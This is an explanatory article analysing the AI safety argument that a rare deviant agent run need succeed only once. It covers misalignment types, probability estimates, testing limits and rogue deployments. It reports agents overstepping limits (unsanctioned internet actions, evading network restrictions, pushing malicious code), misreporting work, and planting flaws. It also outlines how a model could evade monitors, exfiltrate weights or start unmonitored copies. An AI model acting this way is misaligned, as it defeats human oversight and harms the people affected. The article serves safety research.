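# The argument that a rare deviant AI run need succeed only once

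## What the argument claims

The argument that a rare deviant AI run need succeed only once is made in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. It concerns AI agents, which are language models that carry out whole tasks by themselves, for instance by writing and running code for hours. Companies and individuals start such agents many millions of times. According to the argument, if even a tiny share of them act against the intentions of the people who built or deployed them, safeguards have to work every time, because a single agent that gets past them may leave behind something that does harm long after the agent has stopped.

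The argument is a chain of at least five claims, although that short form makes it sound almost self-evident. Good evidence for one claim is often no evidence for the next.

### One model, many runs

A language model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed until the developer trains the model again. To run the model, a computer applies the weights to some text and generates more text a small piece at a time, usually picking each piece with a random draw. In an agent, software runs the model in a loop. It carries out any command in the model's output, such as opening a file or running a test, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again.

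An agent run is one continuous piece of work by an AI agent, from when the task is set to when the process ends. Thousands of runs can use the same weights at once, each on its own task. When a run ends, its working text is normally discarded and the weights are unchanged. Anything that outlasts the run must exist somewhere else, such as in a file, a program or another computer.

Runs of a model with identical weights can behave differently, because behaviour also depends on everything the model has read since the task began and on random sampling. Each result feeds into the next step, so two runs with the same instructions can end up behaving very differently. A model can therefore behave well on a million tasks and badly on the next without any change to its weights.

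A deviant run is one in which an AI pursues ends its developer or user did not authorise, whatever the cause. An agent that bypasses an access restriction because the restriction was in its way has deviated. Mistakes in carrying out an authorised task, such as tidying the wrong folder, do not count.

### Misalignment that shows everywhere, and misalignment that shows rarely

Misalignment is the general term for a model's disposition to act against what its developer or user intends. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives the definitions useful here. It assesses Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had released only to a small set of customers.

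Anthropic calls misalignment coherent when the model is well described as a single, broadly consistent misaligned agent. Misaligned computation then helps cause most of what the model does, even if the agent is careful enough to look harmless in many situations. Misalignment is context-dependent when the model is better described as a collection of sub-agents that different inputs bring out, at least one of them misaligned. In contexts that don't bring out a misaligned sub-agent, the model is actually safe rather than pretending to be. These are the ends of a spectrum, and Anthropic suggests a rough measure of a model's place on it, which is the fraction of all possible inputs that would trigger misaligned computation, as judged with perfect tools for looking inside the model.

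Anthropic regards coherent misalignment as more dangerous than occasional misalignment. A model that is misaligned on most inputs will probably be misaligned when the best opportunity for harm comes along, and it can take small steps in separate runs that add up to a large one. If its misalignment surfaced in training and survived, the model has probably also learned to look harmless. A model that is misaligned only occasionally lacks most of these advantages. During a misaligned run, it cannot rely on its other runs to help, unless an early run gains real control over what later runs read or the same trigger keeps recurring. Such a model can help audit other models, provided their failures are independent.

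Misalignment that only a few inputs trigger is, however, much harder to catch before release. Anthropic audits a model by running it through many test scenarios, including some staged temptations, and looking for bad behaviour or for bad intentions in its written reasoning. If a large share of inputs trigger misalignment, at least one scenario will probably reveal it. If very few do, even among hostile or high-stakes inputs, the audit may miss it altogether. An audit of ten thousand scenarios would most likely find nothing wrong with a model that fails once in a million runs, even if the scenarios resembled real use perfectly. Anthropic accordingly says that its audits provide less evidence about narrow context-dependent misalignment, and that here it relies relatively more on trial use inside the company and on monitoring.

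According to Anthropic, possible sources of such narrow misalignment include habits that a model picks up from the raw text of its early training and that later training fails to suppress, and accidental lessons from data that looks harmless item by item. The company sees no reason to expect misalignment from these sources to be strategic or covert. The main risk it sees is that the context that triggers the bad behaviour might also happen to be a good opportunity to do damage, a coincidence it expects to be "rare, but possible".

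The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's later report of August 2026, doubts that coincidence is the right word. The context that triggers the misalignment could be the model's own confidence that nobody is testing it, or its having a lot to gain. Deviant runs would then be few and well aimed. The objection is sound as far as it goes, since a definition by breadth says nothing about where the narrow region lies, and Anthropic itself allows that good opportunities and the propensity to take them may go together. (The August report, by thezvi's account, uses "pervasive" for misalignment over a broad range of inputs and reserves "coherent" for the pursuit of some consistent goal.)

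A coherently misaligned model might also produce rare deviant runs on purpose, acting so seldom that audits miss it. Anthropic tested whether models could do this by asking them to perform a harmless action at a set low rate. Two earlier Claude models could do it when the prompt supplied an obvious source of randomness or a ready-made method. Mythos Preview did worse, and in more realistic settings without those aids, every model tested never took the action. This is evidence against deliberate rarity in these models, especially since the test made the task easier by letting them reason openly about the choice, but it is not evidence about rare deviant runs that are unplanned.

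### Where the saying comes from

The slogan's wording comes from the IRA, the paramilitary organisation that fought British rule in Northern Ireland. On 12 October 1984 an IRA bomb exploded at the Grand Hotel in Brighton during the Conservative Party conference. It killed five people and injured over 30, according to RTÉ, but its target, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, survived. The IRA claimed responsibility later that morning, according to The Journal. The Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document* quotes the statement, in which the IRA said it had been unlucky that day and went on, "we only have to be lucky once. You will have to be lucky always."

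Computer security specialists call this asymmetry the defender's dilemma. An intruder needs to find only one server, account or program that an organisation failed to secure, so the organisation must secure them all. However, an intruder who wants to stay hidden must also avoid every mistake.

Two features of the Brighton case do not automatically carry over to AI agents. First, the IRA was threatening to kill someone, and death is irreversible, so the threat needed no further premise about whether success would last. Second, the "we" in the IRA's statement was a single organisation with a settled purpose, which would remember the failure and plan the next attempt. Runs of a model with context-dependent misalignment do not form such a group. Two runs may deviate a month apart for unrelated reasons, with neither knowing about the other. This does not defeat the argument, which requires only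 one success by any run, but it does mean we can no longer assume that deviant runs want anything lasting.

### The premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Given enough runs, some deviate.
2. Some of the deviant runs attempt a step that would outlast the run.
3. Some of these attempts succeed.
4. A success is durable: its effect goes on, or can start again, after the run has ended.
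5. Nobody finds the effect and undoes it before it does serious harm.

Therefore defenders must stop every attempt.

The slogan includes only premises 1 and 3, the deviant run and the success. It leaves out premises 2, 4 and 5, which are the weakest parts of the argument.

Premise 1 is the least controversial. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents recognised that the attack was not intended but joined in anyway. One noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part in the attack.

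Premise 2 is different, because an agent that breaks a rule to finish its task has deviated but may not have tried to leave anything behind. In most of the worrying incidents that Anthropic reports for Mythos Preview, the model took reckless measures to complete a difficult task that a user had set. In rare cases, earlier versions of the model also seemed to cover up what they had done, which is closer to what the argument needs but still falls short. Counting deviant runs therefore overstates the number of attempts that matter, perhaps by a great deal.

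One of premises 3 and 4 can also be true without the other. For example, a run might manage to start a second copy of the model on a machine that its owner wipes every night. The attempt would succeed, but its effect would be gone by morning. Premise 5 concerns what defenders do after a success, which the slogan leaves out.

Even if all five premises are granted, the conclusion that defenders must stop every attempt is stronger than they warrant. The premises refer only to "some" attempts and "some" successes, so they imply only that defenders must stop the attempts whose effects they would fail to repair. The stronger conclusion also requires that defenders cannot tell beforehand which attempts those are, and that even one would be intolerable. The word "some" also leaves the size of the danger unspecified. Each premise stands for a fraction, and the danger depends on the product of those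 fractions and the number of runs.

Anthropic's own method is similar but has fewer parts. To cause harm by one of the routes the company studies, a model must attempt the harmful action and succeed. The company therefore assesses alignment to judge whether the model would make the attempt, and monitoring and security to judge whether the attempt would succeed. According to thezvi, the August 2026 report instead multiplies three terms: the probability that a given type of misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

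### Concentrated failures and durable effects

One success is enough only if a few actions can cause serious harm. Redwood Research works on AI control, meaning safeguards that should hold even when a model is trying to defeat them. Its *Prioritizing threats for AI control* calls a failure "concentrated" when something quite bad can happen in a small number of actions, potentially in a single run. An agent that ends up running unmonitored inside its developer's data centre would be a concentrated failure. Wearing down the quality of a company's safety research usually would not be, since that takes bad work in a great many actions. Redwood Research allows for exceptions, such as an unusually critical piece of work that a few acts of sabotage could ruin, but expects developers to spot these cases fairly easily and examine them more closely.

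Against concentrated failures, Redwood Research recommends sometimes holding up a suspicious action until someone has reviewed it. Where nothing very bad can happen quickly, reviewing actions afterwards is often enough, even with a substantial delay. A comment beneath the post points out that a failure can take very few actions and still leave defenders time to respond. For example, a single batch of bad training data could make the next model misaligned, but the developer has until the next training run to find it. Premise 5 depends on how long defenders have to respond, rather than on how few actions the failure takes.

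Two examples help clarify what "durable" means. If a run deletes a file, the file stays deleted after the run ends, so the loss is durable in a weak sense. But the deviation is no longer active, and restoring a backup repairs the damage. If a run saves a note for later runs to read, the note is durable in a stronger sense. It has no effect unless a run reads it, but each time a run reads it and acts on it, the deviation starts again, possibly months after the first run ended.

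A running copy of the model can have effects without anything reading it. It keeps acting for as long as it has a computer to run on, and it can do things the first run never set out to do. (Strictly, the copy's process is a separate run, so the lasting effect of one deviant run is another run.) The slogan that a deviant run need succeed only once is persuasive mainly because of this case, and an argument about running copies should not use deleted files as examples.

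A weakness of dormant effects is that someone can find them before they act. The Brighton bomber hid his bomb in a hotel room 24 days before it went off, according to the Irish Examiner. The bomb lasted until then, but a search could have found it at any point.

### Who makes the argument

A version of the argument appears briefly in Redwood Research's *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers*. A schemer is a model that behaves well for strategic reasons, in order to gain power later. The post asks whether models that scheme during training will go on to act against their developers once deployed, and its author tentatively guesses that about 60 per cent of them never would, at the levels of capability he has in mind. But he adds that even an AI that seldom recognises an opportunity to attack can pose concentrated risk. For example, it could launch a rogue deployment, a copy of the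 model running without its developer's safety measures, at an unpredictable moment. Sabotaging safety research would require more frequent attacks.

Redwood Research qualifies this claim in the next sentence, saying it is highly plausible that a training-time schemer would be so unlikely ever to attack that it presents no risk. The claim that one rare attack could be enough is therefore about severity, and it leaves open whether an attack would ever happen.

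Großmann, of the German research centre DFKI, goes further under the heading "Tail Risks Dominate at Scale". He argues that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough, for three reasons. A very small failure rate still produces many failures when people use a system millions of times. A single failure can spread to many other systems if the AI can replicate itself. And over time, competitive and evolutionary pressure may favour behaviour that helps a system persist, at the expense of alignment. He also answers the objection that approximate alignment may be enough in practice. He agrees that many applications do not need perfect behaviour, but replies that rare failures can accumulate, spread and be amplified.

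The passage contains two arguments. The first is that many small failures add up, which would be true even if every failure ended with its run within a minute. The second is that one failure is enough because it spreads, and only this one supports the slogan. It rests on replication, for which Großmann cites other people's work without giving a probability. The passage supports its more modest closing statement, that nobody may simply assume rarity solves the problem, but not the heading's claim that tail risks dominate.

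### What developers say about the overall risk

Some AI developers now publish risk reports, in which they estimate how likely their models are to contribute to catastrophic harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under the third version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks. Anthropic expected to publish one every three to six months. Risk reports assess the safeguards around models as well as what the models can do, and they include models that the company uses only internally. A system card, the technical document released with a model, deals mostly with that model's capabilities.

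The first assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), judged the risk that misaligned autonomous actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe to be very low but not fully negligible. METR independently reviewed the work. The February 2026 report rated the risk of sabotage by AI models "very low but not negligible", and the April assessment of Mythos Preview rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The system card for the next models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, initially gave the rating as "low" in its summary. Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match the body.

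In August 2026 the grade rose from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. thezvi describes the reasoning a little differently, saying that the report's individual claims still point to a very low risk, but that Anthropic chose the higher grade out of caution because it had become less certain of them. The August grade is not exactly comparable with February's, since the heading had changed from sabotage to misalignment in high-stakes settings. Each grade also covers the whole chain, from the first deviation to harm that nobody repaired, so the rise does not by itself show which link Anthropic now trusts less.

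## How a small chance per run adds up over millions of runs

Let q be the chance that a single agent run achieves a lasting success, meaning that it leaves behind something that outlasts the run and does serious harm before anyone undoes it. The slogan is about the first such success, so the relevant quantity is the chance of at least one among all N runs of a model.

### From one run to many

One run passes without a lasting success with probability 1 − q. Suppose that runs are independent, so that knowing how one run turned out would not help anyone predict another. The chance that all N runs pass is then 1 − q multiplied by itself N times, and the chance of at least one lasting success is the remainder:

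P = 1 − (1 − q)^N

When q is very small, 1 − q almost equals e^(−q), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. (The two differ by about half the square of q, which is far too little to matter here.) Swapping one for the other gives a formula that is easier to use:

P ≈ 1 − e^(−Nq)

The product Nq is the average number of lasting successes in N runs. When Nq is small, P is nearly equal to it, so an Nq of 0.01 means a chance of about 1 per cent. An Nq of 1 gives 63 per cent, because an average of one success still leaves a 37 per cent chance of none. An Nq of 3 gives 95 per cent, and beyond that the chance rises slowly towards 100 per cent.

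Großmann is right about scale to the extent that more runs can cancel out gains in the safety of each run. Over 100 million runs, P stays below 1 per cent only if q is below about 1 in 10 billion. Over 10 billion runs, q has to be below about 1 in a trillion. If a developer makes each run a hundred times safer but customers start a hundred times as many runs, P does not fall.

### The four chances inside q

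Under the argument's premises, with the third and fourth merged, q is the product of four chances: that a run deviates, that it then attempts a durable step, that the attempt has an effect that outlasts the run, and that nobody undoes the effect in time. Each chance after the first is calculated only among the runs that passed the previous stage.

Nobody has measured all four, so the figures in this example are illustrative, chosen to give round results. The example assumes 100 million runs, of which 1 in 100,000 deviates. In the first case, each of the later chances is 1 in 10. In the second case, only 1 in 100 deviant runs attempts a durable step and only 1 in 100 attempts succeeds, with everything else unchanged.

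| Average number among 100 million runs | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Deviant runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attempts at a durable step | 100 | 10 |
| Attempts that succeed | 10 | 0.1 |
| Successes that nobody undoes in time | 1 | 0.01 |
| Chance of at least one lasting success | 63% | 1% |

The two cases have the same number of deviant runs. Most published figures about misbehaving agents are deviation rates, and a deviation rate alone, however precise, is not enough to tell whether the danger is 63 per cent or 1 per cent.

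Multiplying the four chances does not require them to be independent of one another, but it does require measuring each one among the right runs. An experiment by Anthropic shows how easily that can go wrong. The company has tests in which a model must carry out a secret side task during an ordinary job without a monitor noticing. It told Mythos Preview to be careful and to attempt the side task only when confident of staying undetected. On one set of tasks, the best such instruction led the model to attempt a single task, and about 35 per cent of its attempts there went unnoticed, a much higher share than usual. Caution had lowered the second chance and raised the third. Anyone who combined the attempt rate of a careful model with the success rate of a careless one would have put q too low. (On the other set of tasks, the same instruction made attempts less successful, so the first result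 may have been a coincidence, as Anthropic acknowledges.)

Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Mythos Preview and found attempts to get round network restrictions in about 0.05 per cent of training episodes, and successful attempts in about 0.01 per cent. About one attempt in five worked, twice the rate in the illustrative example. But in every case the reviewers saw, the model used the access only to finish its task, so these successful deviations included no durable step and add nothing to q.

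### Runs that share a flaw

The formula assumes that runs are independent, which is doubtful for runs of one model because they all use the same weights.

The formula still works when some runs are riskier than others. A run with broad permissions on a company's servers, for example, is surely riskier than one that corrects spelling. If each run has its own q and the runs are independent, the chance of no lasting success is still close to e raised to minus the sum of the q's, so the average q can be used in the formula however much the runs differ in risk.

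Uncertainty about q that all the runs share lowers the chance of any success, even when the average q is the same. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the model has a flaw that makes q one in a million, and that q is zero without the flaw. The average q is then 1 in 100 million, as in the first case of the table, and the average number of lasting successes over 100 million runs is again one. But the chance of any success is now only about 1 per cent, because successes can occur only if the flaw exists. If it does, the runs produce around 100 successes, and at least one is practically certain.

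The average number of successes is the same in both cases, but P differs because it is the chance of at least one success, and successes after the first don't raise it. With independent runs and an average of one success, there is a 37 per cent chance of none, a 37 per cent chance of exactly one, and a 26 per cent chance of two or more. With the shared flaw, one world in a hundred has a hundred successes and the rest have none, so ninety-nine of every hundred successes add nothing to P. P rises less and less steeply as q grows, so averaging P over the possible values of q always gives a lower result than putting the average q into the formula. The 63 per cent is therefore the highest P can be for that average q, at least where a shared but unknown q is the only link between runs.

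This is a serious objection to multiplying an average failure rate by a very large number of runs. It is less reassuring than it seems, for two reasons. First, the 1 per cent was an assumption, and if the chance of the flaw were 50 per cent, P would be 50 per cent too. Second, the 1 per cent covers only one model, and developers keep releasing new ones. If fifty successive models each had an independent 1 per cent chance of such a flaw and each ran 100 million times, the chance of at least one lasting success would be about 40 per cent.

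Clustering also changes what defenders would see. If the later chances stay at 1 in 10 each, a flawed model would produce about 100,000 deviant runs, 10,000 attempts at a durable step and 100 lasting successes. The formula assumes that all N runs go ahead, but a developer who noticed even a few of those attempts might stop the remaining runs.

### What testing can rule out

Suppose testers run a model n times and see no failures. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)^n, or about e^(−nr). That chance drops to 5 per cent when nr is about 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. Any rate above 3/n would produce at least one failure in more than 95 per cent of such tests, so 3/n is the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

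A test of a million runs without a failure therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of 3 in a million. At that rate, 100 million runs in real use would produce about 300 failures. To lower the limit on q to 1 in 100 million by direct testing, testers would need 300 million runs without a failure, three times the number in real use. Even then, P for those 100 million runs could still be as high as 63 per cent.

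Testers count any deviation as a failure, even if it causes no serious harm. An upper limit on the deviation rate is also an upper limit on q, since q cannot exceed the deviation rate, the first of its four factors. The later factors can lower that limit. If a million clean runs put the deviation rate below 3 in a million, and the other three chances are 1 in 10 each, Nq is at most 0.3 and P at most 26 per cent. Developers can study those later chances in staged exercises, in which researchers tell a model to attempt the forbidden step. This takes far fewer runs than waiting for a spontaneous attempt, but it assumes that staged attempts resemble real ones.

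Actual tests before release are much smaller. In its automated audit of Mythos Preview, Anthropic had another model probe it in 2,300 sessions, based on about 1,150 scenarios. Even if none of those sessions had shown deviant behaviour, the upper limit on its rate would be about 1 in 770 sessions. Anthropic also tested the model for 24 hours before letting staff use it as an agent. That test missed the most worrying behaviour, partly because such behaviour is rare, and Anthropic found it only later, while monitoring internal use.

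Shared flaws have the advantage of being easier to detect in testing. A test of 5 million runs would almost certainly reveal a flaw that makes one run in a million fail, but it would have only a 5 per cent chance of catching an independent failure rate of 1 in 100 million. Clean results are also stronger evidence, since three million of them would cut the chance that the model has the flaw from 1 per cent to about 0.05 per cent.

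All of this assumes that the test runs resemble real use and that the testers recognise a failure when one occurs. If they recognise only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. If the flaw needs a trigger that the test never includes, clean runs provide no evidence about it, however many there are.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate a failure rate without waiting for failures to occur at their natural frequency. One way is to make failures more common and then correct the estimate for that change. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, do this by altering the model. They hold the input fixed and estimate how often random sampling would lead the original model to a specified bad output. Plain repetition would take a billion tries, on average, to produce an output with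 a probability of one in a billion.

Researchers can estimate the probability of a rare event by adjusting a copy of the model's weights until the copy produces the event often. They sample from the copy and give each output y that counts as the event a weight of p(y)/p′(y), where p(y) is the output's probability under the original model and p′(y) is its probability under the copy. All other outputs get a weight of zero. The average weight over all samples is the estimate. If an output that counts as the event is ten million times more likely under the copy, each appearance of it gets a weight of one ten-millionth.

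Making a good copy is the hard part, because at first the event never occurs and there is nothing to learn from. The method therefore uses a substitute score that rises as the model gets closer to the event. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the substitute might be the probability of a delete command. The copy may also learn one easy way of producing the event and miss others that the original model would be more likely to take. The estimate is then usually too low, but occasionally far too high when a missed output turns up. To limit this, the method penalizes the copy for straying too far from the original, and adjusts the strength of the penalty as the weights become more or less stable.

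Yang and colleagues tried the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, each with an independently calculated reference value. The method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain repetition for events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion in the family that was easiest to verify, counting the computing needed to train the copy. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller of two models, estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million were off by no more than a factor of about 16 in 95 per cent of repetitions.

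That is impressive for events that nobody could otherwise count, but 1.2 orders of magnitude is a factor of 16. If Nq is 1, an error of that size in either direction could put P anywhere from 6 per cent to near certainty. The models were also small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The mismatch between copy and original grows with every piece of text generated, which suggests the method would do worse on agent runs that go on for hours. And because the method keeps the input fixed, an input that triggers a narrow misalignment has to be found some other way.

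Variation between inputs is the subject of Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They examine a forecasting method that Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025. Testers give every test input a risk score for how close the model comes to failing on it, such as the probability of a harmful reply, so that even a test with no failures yields information. They then look at the highest scores. If S(τ) is the share of inputs that score above τ, the method assumes that at the top end

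log S(τ) ≈ aτ + b

which is a straight line. Testers fit the line to the highest test scores and extend it to the score that only one input in n would exceed, where n is the number of inputs expected in real use. That score is the forecast of the worst case.

Schwarzer and Niekum identify three sources of error in such forecasts. Noise makes the forecast too pessimistic on the usual settings. Curvature can push it either way, because the real scores need not follow a straight line. The most dangerous error arises when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. The line then describes only the ordinary inputs, so the forecast is too low. On toxic prompts from real users, with risk scored by the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word, the forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tried. In one example, chosen because its error was large, it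 was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

Their remedy is to train the model so that its worst scores fall on the line that its ordinary high scores predict, while blocking any change that would improve the forecast by making the model riskier. This cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model must keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simple simulated world with rare traps. Worst-case risk fell about as much as it did under training aimed directly at reducing it, or more. The results are encouraging, but both settings are artificial, and the language models in the training experiments had at most 8 billion parameters. The method also forecasts how bad the single worst input will be, rather than q, which concerns how often failures happen.

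Schwarzer and Niekum avoid methods that deliberately produce many failures, because severe failures may be dangerous even during a test, whereas Yang and colleagues need a copy of the model that fails often. This difference hardly matters for a small model producing forbidden words. But if researchers altered a copy of a capable agent with working tools to attempt actions with lasting effects, they would have to contain it very carefully.

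Neither method has yet produced an estimate of q for a deployed agent. Both also require a precise description of the failure in advance, but an unplanned deviation may take a form that nobody thought to describe.

### Rates that developers and testers have reported

The lowest published rates come from Anthropic, which used an automated system to review Mythos Preview's work for its own staff after the fact. In the system card, Anthropic reports clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 2 in a million of the model's responses (0.0002 per cent). All the clear instances involved earlier versions, and the monitoring found none in the final one. In some of them, the model planted flaws in software it was supposed to be checking and reported them as flaws it had found, though only inside a test environment. In another, it tried to post a comment online despite an instruction to change nothing,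 and called this an accident when the post was refused.

Other deviations were more common. Attempts to get round a restriction to complete the user's task appeared in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions, a limit fifty times as high as 0.0002 per cent. The lower figure therefore covers only part of the first of the four chances.

The rate is also per completion, and an agent run may consist of hundreds of completions, so the rate per run would be higher. If a run had 100 completions, each with an independent 2-in-a-million chance of dishonesty, about 1 run in 5,000 would include some. The figure also depends on what the automated reviewer noticed, and it describes use by Anthropic's employees, whose tasks may differ considerably from the public's. Most importantly, a lie about a finished task need not involve any durable step. Multiplying 0.0002 per cent by 100 million gives an upper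 limit of 200 dishonest completions, which is useful to know about a model but does not show how many lasting successes to expect.

At the other extreme, *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes 122 test runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, or 8 per cent, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Of the 19 such actions the institute counted, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

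The rates differ more when broken down by model. Mythos 5 deviated in nine of its 43 runs, about 21 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, about 3 per cent. The other five models never deviated, but they had only 44 runs between them, which by the rule of three rules out only rates above about 7 per cent.

The conditions explain much of the difference from Anthropic's figure. AISI allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to see the most the models could do. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not be solved within the permitted scope. The mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, since some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings, and it would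 be wrong to apply the 8 per cent figure to ordinary use.

The runs were not independent either. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and materials it had created, and later agents found and used them. A shared flaw also makes runs dependent, but here one run changed the chances of later runs. If the runs were independent, 10 in 122 would be compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 15 per cent. Because some of the ten runs built on others, they provide fewer than ten separate pieces of evidence, and the real uncertainty is wider.

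Several agents attempted steps with lasting effects. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, which a human maintainer refused. Some lasting effects did occur on a small scale, because later agents reused materials left over from an earlier run. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, so the count for q, which requires serious harm, is zero in 122 runs. By the rule of three, the upper limit on q is about 2.5 per cent per run. That limit applies only to those models under those conditions, and even then it assumes that the runs were independent.

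## Copies of the model running outside supervision

The argument is strongest when a deviant run starts another copy of the model somewhere the developer is not watching. The copy can keep making its own attempts after the original run ends, whereas a run that deletes a file has done its harm by then. A single early success can therefore replace the long string of successes that serious harm would otherwise require.

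### Rogue deployments

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research introduced the idea of a rogue deployment in *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* (2024). A rogue deployment is a copy of a model running without the safety measures that its developers normally apply to every use, including use by their own staff. For example, a weaker but more trusted model might read everything the model writes, while security controls keep the weights from leaving the data centre.

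A rogue deployment can take two main forms. In an external rogue deployment, someone or something copies the weights out of the data centre (exfiltration) and runs them on hardware the developer does not control. In an internal rogue deployment, the copy runs on the developer's own machines, but outside the monitoring that covers authorised use. Shlegeris also includes copies that hackers, spies or careless employees start, whereas the slogan concerns only copies that a model starts itself.

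He is concerned mainly because starting such a copy is much easier than causing a catastrophe. He uses "catastrophe" to mean an end result, such as an AI starting a war or amassing power, and deliberately excludes the escape itself. A model that is not far more capable than people would need to take a great many actions to cause one, and safety measures could catch it at each step. But a model that already has access to its own weights may need only a short program to start an unmonitored copy.

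Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor has a 1 per cent chance of catching each suspicious action, independently of the others. If a plan needs 500 such actions and the monitor reads them all, the plan goes undetected with a probability of 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent. But if the model can start an unmonitored copy with the first three actions, it has a 0.99^3, or 97 per cent, chance of getting that far undetected, and the copy can then carry out the remaining 497 with no monitor reading them.

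The 0.7 per cent figure assumes that the monitor's chances of catching each action are independent. A blind spot that covered all 500 actions would let the model carry out the whole plan under supervision. Shlegeris lists a lasting way to fool the monitor as one route to catastrophe that needs no rogue deployment.

A copy does not need much time or hardware at first. Shlegeris gives the example of a copy that has ten GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models, for one hour. That is very little by a developer's standards, but he thinks the copy could take thousands of unrestricted actions, one after another, to find a way to keep running after the hour ends. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of working, a thousand attempts would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

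Shlegeris proposes that developers split their safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe to use, into two claims about the period when safety measures are in place. The first is that the model will not directly cause a catastrophe. The second is that no rogue deployment, meaning a copy of the model running outside supervision, will begin. This is close to the slogan's idea that defenders must stop every attempt. Preventing every rogue deployment is a sensible target, but a single failure does not make a catastrophe certain, because the copy must still survive and do the work needed to cause one.

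### What an outside copy needs in order to last

AISI's *RepliBench* tests whether AI agents could copy themselves across the internet, and divides this task into four capabilities. An agent must obtain the model's weights, install them on new computers, find money or computing power to run them, and keep its access to those computers while evading human control.

The weights are the most valuable item and the best guarded. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave sensitive parts of its network, which makes the weights of a large model slow to copy out because they take up several terabytes. At an illustrative limit of one megabyte per second, sending two terabytes would take 23 days. The company also requires a second employee to approve requests for access to weights, restricts where anyone can store them, admits only devices it has approved, and searches its central logs for unusual activity.

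Self-replication requires more than copying the weights. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it as deploying a complete, working replica on other machines without human supervision, including the application code and software environment as well as the weights. Hardware is a further obstacle. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware than smaller ones. A frontier model therefore probably could not run on a machine whose loss nobody would notice, although a small model might.

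A copy must pay for hardware unless it steals access, and financial services check their customers' identities. AISI expected those checks to be a significant barrier for any agent without human helpers.

Avoiding shutdown differs from the other requirements because the copy has to manage it continuously. If a copy had a 1 per cent chance of discovery each day, it would have only about a 3 per cent chance of lasting a year. On this point the slogan turns around, and the copy is the one that has to be lucky always. It can escape that position only by making further copies faster than people find them. But a larger operation is easier to notice, and hardware suppliers who know about it can refuse to serve it. (Stopping a copy does not retrieve the weights, which anyone who still has the file can start again.)

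### Evidence from replication tests

AISI first ran RepliBench on seven frontier models. The best model scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on nine groups when given the hardest versions. The scores are pass@10, which counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. This measure suits an argument about succeeding once, but a model can score well on it while failing most attempts. If attempts are independent, a success rate of 7 per cent per attempt is enough for a pass@10 of 50 per cent. Outside a test, the failed attempts might alert someone.

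The models were good at renting computers from cloud providers and handling cryptocurrency. But they all failed the identity check, and they struggled to get past the more realistic protections on model weights or to set up agents that would keep running. AISI also saw models refuse tasks after noticing that the environment was simulated, or claim to have finished work they had not begun. Some failures therefore reflected unwillingness or carelessness, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

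Scores have risen quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time across 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They did best at obtaining computing power and money, and worst at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them.

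An agent has to complete every stage to replicate, so its chance of replicating can be well below its average success rate of 60 per cent. If there were four independent stages with a 60 per cent chance each, it would complete all of them 13 per cent of the time. With 90 per cent at two stages and 30 per cent at the other two, the average would be the same, but the agent would complete all four only 7 per cent of the time. The stages with the lowest success rates limit the overall chance most, and in AISI's results those are the stages that make a copy durable.

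AISI considered the models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. Its tasks are simplified, and a real agent would have to complete several in sequence without anyone noticing. Even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to without being prompted, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the institute had not yet seen evidence of spontaneous attempts.

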